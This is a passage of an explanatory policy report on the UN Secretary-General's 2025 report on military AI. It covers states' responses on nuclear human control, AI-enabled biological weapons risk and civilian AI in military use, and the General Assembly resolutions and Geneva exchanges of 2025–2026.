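| North Korea | None in the fact sheet | Against |

A state could therefore support the principle and still vote against the resolution. Some states may have opposed the resolution because it asked for more than a promise about the final decision, but the vote totals do not show their reasons.

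Guterres had asked the nine nuclear-armed States to agree on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Seven have now said something close to this, but in separate statements of differing scope. The Arms Control Association found no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed States on how to put the principle into practice.

### Chemical and biological weapons (paragraph 60)

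Guterres wrote that AI can make it easier for States and non-State actors to develop or acquire chemical and biological weapons. He urged governments to meet their treaty obligations in full, systematically evaluate how AI affects the treaties, and prepare to respond.

Austria and Germany described how AI might lower the barrier to developing biological weapons. Austria wrote that large language models supply expertise on demand, possibly including help with modifying pathogens, and that smaller weapons programmes would be harder to detect. Germany was concerned that someone might combine synthetic biology with tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, to design new proteins whose altered DNA sequences escape detection. It also feared that human genome data could help in making biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups.

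Neither government cited a test or an incident. A group with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the danger is smaller from an isolated amateur than from a State or a well-funded organization that already has a laboratory.

New Zealand pointed out that the treaties already cover such weapons. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions both contain a "general-purpose criterion", which prohibits agents by their intended purpose rather than by a fixed list. A new toxin designed with AI is therefore illegal as a weapon even if it was unknown when governments wrote the treaties. This supports Guterres's emphasis on existing obligations.

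Enforcement is harder, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system and terrorist groups are not parties to either treaty. AI might also help with enforcement. Austria suggested using it to trace illicit payments for weapons programmes, and South Korea suggested using it to identify early signs that someone had used chemical or biological weapons.

### Civilian AI in military use (paragraph 61)

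Guterres called the possible military use of civilian AI "a growing cause for concern" because AI is easy to repurpose, which makes oversight, transparency and accountability more difficult. He asked States to examine carefully how the line between civilian and military development was blurring.

Norway expected that armed forces could easily adapt many civilian logistics applications, but warned that relying on commercial systems could leave them dependent on outside suppliers and without control over updates. Greece was concerned that generative AI in military equipment might devise new solutions on its own as battlefield conditions changed.

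Austria's reply gives an example of how oversight can fail. The European Union's AI Act regulates civilian systems but not those developed for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army commissioned its own version of a delivery company's routing software, that version could fall outside the Act even though most of the code was the same.

Microsoft shared some of Guterres's concern, warning that the uncontrolled spread of AI, especially through open-source models, could give States, terrorists and cyber mercenaries capabilities that once required major investment. It recommended security audits, international guidelines on military data and norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, backed "where appropriate" by monitoring or compliance mechanisms. Its submission is dated 24 May 2024, which must be wrong because the text cites a resolution adopted that December.

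Microsoft also wanted regulation to avoid "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements" and favoured voluntary codes of conduct. These preferences may be sensible, but they also suit a large supplier. The submission does not discuss what a supplier should do when a customer uses an ordinary commercial service for military purposes, the situation in paragraph 61. Indonesia argued more directly that companies should monitor, communicate and address the risks of their products.

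Japan found civilian and security technologies extremely difficult to distinguish in practice, and feared that treating particular kinds of AI as a problem could discourage civilian innovation. India preferred rules based on how AI is used, which would spare civilian research, but Guterres did not propose a way to detect when that use changes.

### The Security Council speech of 24 September 2025

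Guterres returned to these subjects less than four months later, in a Security Council debate on AI. "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," he said, according to UNRIC. He also repeated, almost unchanged, his position that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans until the weapons are eliminated.

He also said that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destroy critical infrastructure "in minutes" and that fabricated audio and video could set off diplomatic crises. States had raised both dangers in paragraph 23 of A/80/78, but he had left them out of his own observations. In UNRIC's account, he did not mention chemical or biological weapons, or the military use of civilian AI.

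On law, he went beyond noting that questions were unresolved and asked for global rules requiring legal reviews, human accountability, safeguards and transparency.

The Secretary-General's position changed most on the use of force. In paragraph 58, he condemns machines with discretion to kill but proposes nothing. In New York, he renewed his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and said he wanted a legally binding instrument by 2026, although governments' agreement that November left the legal status open. He also said that human control and judgement must be preserved "in every use of force", which would cover an officer working from a list of recommended targets as well as an autonomous drone.

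## The recommendation for a dedicated UN process and how States responded

After describing the dangers of military AI, Guterres used the last five paragraphs of A/80/78 to address where governments should discuss them. He recommended that governments work towards a new UN process.

### The argument in paragraphs 62 to 66

Guterres began with regional organizations, which he considered "uniquely equipped" to develop transparency and confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between States. He gave no example, but two neighbouring States that patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats could, for instance, tell each other in advance where the boats will operate and keep a telephone line open in case one strays. Neither would have to reveal how its software works. Such an arrangement would do little for rivals on different continents.

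In paragraph 63 Guterres wrote that governments already discussed peaceful uses of AI at the UN, notably under the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, but had considered military AI largely outside UN forums. He called resolution 79/239 and his own report "notable first steps" towards changing that. In paragraph 64 he said that all States should be able to take a meaningful part, and that some would need capacity-building (training and practical help) to do so. In paragraph 65 he wrote that governments need to hear from both the private sector, which drives most innovation in AI, and universities, which hold much of the knowledge. He thought the General Assembly had "proved adept" at setting up discussions of this kind.

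The Secretary-General therefore recommended in paragraph 66 that States use the General Assembly's eightieth session (September 2025 to September 2026) to take "concrete steps" towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

These premises support holding the discussion at the UN, but they don't quite show that the discussion needs a new process. Every member State already has a seat in the First Committee, which is also part of the UN. Guterres did not explain why existing bodies would be inadequate. Paragraph 65 comes closest to giving a reason, since States could design a new process from the start to include companies and researchers.

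The Secretary-General also left the main design choices to governments. He did not name a forum, propose a voting rule, or specify whether participants should exchange views, draft principles or negotiate. He expressed no preference between a treaty and voluntary norms.

He has been far more definite on LAWS. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes a Security Council debate on 24 November 2026 in which he again urged governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on these weapons. The difference is understandable, because no single prohibition would suit military uses of AI as different as maintaining trucks and drawing up target lists. A vague recommendation was probably also easier for divided governments to accept.

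### Initiatives outside the UN

States listed seven international initiatives of their own in paragraph 41 of the United Nations report, and two of them matter most here. The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process, a series of summits that also includes companies and researchers. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. The United States led the other, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments.

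REAIM and the Political Declaration have both since lost momentum. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 States signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration, although the text had gained considerable support among like-minded governments. Kenya is due to host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

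Paragraph 42 contains two complaints about such initiatives, neither attributed to a named State. One is that they could fragment the field. Separate talks may produce overlapping texts, and a small foreign ministry may not be able to attend them all. But some division of labour may be useful. Bruun and colleagues describe AI as a many-sided issue that requires a many-sided response, and a summit with software companies can do things that a committee of diplomats cannot. A new UN process would also add to the number of forums unless it replaced some of them. Guterres did not propose closing any, and in paragraph 62 he encouraged additional regional work.

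The other complaint, that the results ignored the views of some States concerned, is stronger. The REAIM organizers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had no part in writing the resulting texts and has little reason to follow them. Initiatives outside the UN can also stall when the leading government loses interest, as the Political Declaration shows.

### What States wanted next

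The States that replied to the UN called for dialogue (para. 45), but they disagreed about its purpose, place and rules.

| Question | Views in the summary | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Some preferred a binding framework; others saw no need for new legal measures at present | 46 |
| Forum | Several suggested a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group; others favoured existing bodies; an unattributed view was that a new UN process would be inappropriate at this time | 52–54 |
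| LAWS | Several wanted them in any discussion of military AI; an unattributed view was that the separate talks on LAWS were complementary | 50 |
| Decisions | An unattributed view was that consensus should guide any UN process | 54 |
| Participants | Many wanted companies, researchers and civil society to take part, but there was also a view that States alone should decide | 48 |

Every UN member may join an open-ended working group. The existing bodies States mentioned were the First Committee, the Security Council, the Conference on Disarmament and the Disarmament Commission. The Conference is a negotiating forum with limited membership, and one suggestion was to use it mainly for AI and nuclear weapons. The Disarmament Commission includes all UN members and develops recommendations.

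Some States considered the GGE the best forum for discussing military AI as a whole. Others objected to its specific mandate and its membership. Only parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have a say in the group's decisions, which leaves out more than 60 UN members.

The questions of legal form and voting are connected because one objection can block a decision under consensus, whereas the General Assembly decides by vote and a handful of opponents cannot stop a resolution. A government that wants no new law can therefore accept talks more safely if they run by consensus, while one that wants a treaty has reason to fear that rule. A middle position on legal form was that States could agree on norms now and turn them into legal commitments later.

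Several States opposed norms of "responsible" development, deployment or use because there was no consensus on the concept (para. 46). That word appears in the titles of both REAIM and the Political Declaration, so a UN process that adopted their texts would have begun with a dispute over it. Several States also insisted that governance should not impede peaceful uses of AI, especially by developing countries (para. 47).

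Guterres took a position on only one of these disputes when he recommended a dedicated process.

### What the Assembly decided in resolution 80/58

The Netherlands and South Korea brought a second draft resolution to the First Committee in autumn 2025. According to an automatic UN transcript, the Dutch representative welcomed the Secretary-General's report and said the sponsors had "taken careful note" of it. In diplomatic language, this does not mean accepting the report's recommendations.

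The committee approved the draft on 6 November, according to the Arms Control Association. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted against, as it had in 2024. The United States also voted against, which was more significant because it had sponsored the first resolution a year earlier. Opposition to a draft was not unusual that autumn, since 49 of the 63 texts the committee adopted went to a recorded vote, according to a United Nations press release.

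The General Assembly responded to Guterres's recommendation in two paragraphs, quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In paragraph 9, the Assembly decided to convene "informal exchanges" in Geneva, where States could share their views on the observations and conclusions in A/80/78. It also asked UNODA to give the First Committee a written factual summary at the eighty-first session, which began in September 2026. Paragraph 10 limited the exchanges to one three-day meeting in 2026 and opened them to all member and observer States, international and regional organizations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry.

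The Assembly followed part of the recommendation. It acted within the session Guterres had named, devoted the meeting to military AI and admitted the outside experts he wanted. But it did not create a standing process, since the participants had no mandate to negotiate a text and the Assembly scheduled no second meeting. Supporters can fairly call the exchanges a "concrete step", because paragraph 66 asked for steps towards a process, not the process itself.

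The request for a factual summary was also narrower than the 2024 request for a "substantive report". In a factual summary, UNODA records what participants said and has less room to advise them on what to do.

### The informal exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), set aside the first session to establish a shared baseline, with an overview of resolution 80/58 and the Secretary-General's report. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

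Government and academic experts told participants about current military uses of AI, such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, much as States had in 2025.

In a session on responses, the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary measures such as exchanging information or pledging to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. But they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that States use the following months to consider what the Assembly might do next.

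More States agreed on the need for a UN process than on what it should produce. According to Just Security, most States wanted a new, universal process at the UN, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Support was weaker in the 2025 report, in which only "several" States suggested a dedicated process. However, the two groups of States were different, so the increase does not prove that many governments had changed their minds.

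Several States argued that such a group should concentrate on specific topics, like confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, whereas Guterres wanted to tackle the subject "comprehensively". The narrower approach is more practical. In a few meetings, officials could draft a form for notifying neighbours about exercises with AI-enabled systems, but they could spend years deciding what military AI includes. However, States might choose the easy topics and avoid targeting, which raises many of the gravest concerns.

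Just Security also warned of "process fatigue", because recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space have made it hard for States of all sizes to participate properly. This makes the equal participation that Guterres wanted harder to achieve. A government with two disarmament diplomats can't cover four meetings at once, even if training helps those diplomats understand AI.

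### The United States, Russia and China

The United States did not attend. According to Just Security, it had argued when the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 that determining the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. This argument is legally weak, because Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member States and a treaty that came out of such talks would bind only the governments that joined it. It is stronger politically, because a norm that most countries accept can become the standard by which they judge American forces, even if the United States has not agreed to it.

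The American absence also raises the question of whether a process without a leading military power can be universal. The article argues that a process is universal if all States may join, even if some do not, and that the United States could join later. This answers the question about membership but doesn't address how effective the process would be. Talks without the United States could still produce useful rules for other countries, but they would have less influence on how American forces use systems such as Maven.

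Washington still supports some UN work on the subject, and it can support research without accepting that the Assembly should negotiate rules. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October UNIDIR announced voluntary guidelines for industry and a forum for governments, companies and researchers.

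Russia attended the exchanges and submitted a working paper, although it had voted against the resolution that convened them. It said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue as long as it was inclusive, worked by consensus and engaged all the major powers. It called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

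Russia preferred the Disarmament Commission as the forum. This had some logic, since the Commission is open to all UN members and has experience drafting recommendations. But it works by consensus, and earlier in 2026 the United States had blocked an agenda item there on emerging technologies, a subject similar to military AI. As a result, the Commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Just Security considered Russia's proposal "perhaps" mischievous. Whatever the motive, a process that has to include the United States, work by consensus and meet in the Commission might never begin.

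Just Security suggests that a new process with a consensus rule might be more acceptable to both countries, because each could block a result it disliked. But under such a rule, any one of the five States that voted against resolution 80/58 could have blocked it. The GGE, which works by consensus, did adopt its characterization of LAWS in September 2026, ten years after governments had set up the group. A consensus rule might be tolerable for confidence-building measures, which work only between willing States. It would be a much greater obstacle to binding limits on targeting.

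China voted for the resolution, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also criticized the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about any rule that would limit its military advantages. Supporting talks commits a government to little, and China's view of a particular limit will be known only when someone proposes one.

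### The third resolution, in autumn 2026

The First Committee would meet in October 2026, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not decide the future of the LAWS talks until their review conference of 16 to 20 November. If the sponsors proposed a military AI process in October, it might duplicate or disrupt those talks, but waiting for the conference risked a year's delay.

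The First Committee adopted the third Dutch-Korean resolution on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, six more than the first received there in 2024, when the United States still supported it. The text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

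A structured dialogue sounds more organized than informal exchanges, but it may not be an open-ended working group, which many States had favoured in June. Whether it is the process Guterres recommended depends on how long it lasts, whether participants can adopt conclusions and whether one State can block them. The word "responsible" may also revive the objection that several States raised in 2025.

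The review conference then committed governments to developing rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any dialogue on military AI that begins before 2028 will therefore overlap with the talks on LAWS.

The resolution also needs a vote in the full Assembly. By 4 December 2026 the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, according to CGTN's Korean-language report *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). The Assembly may have voted on the Dutch-Korean text at about the same time, as it did in 2025 (on 1 December), or it could vote later in the month, as it did in 2024.
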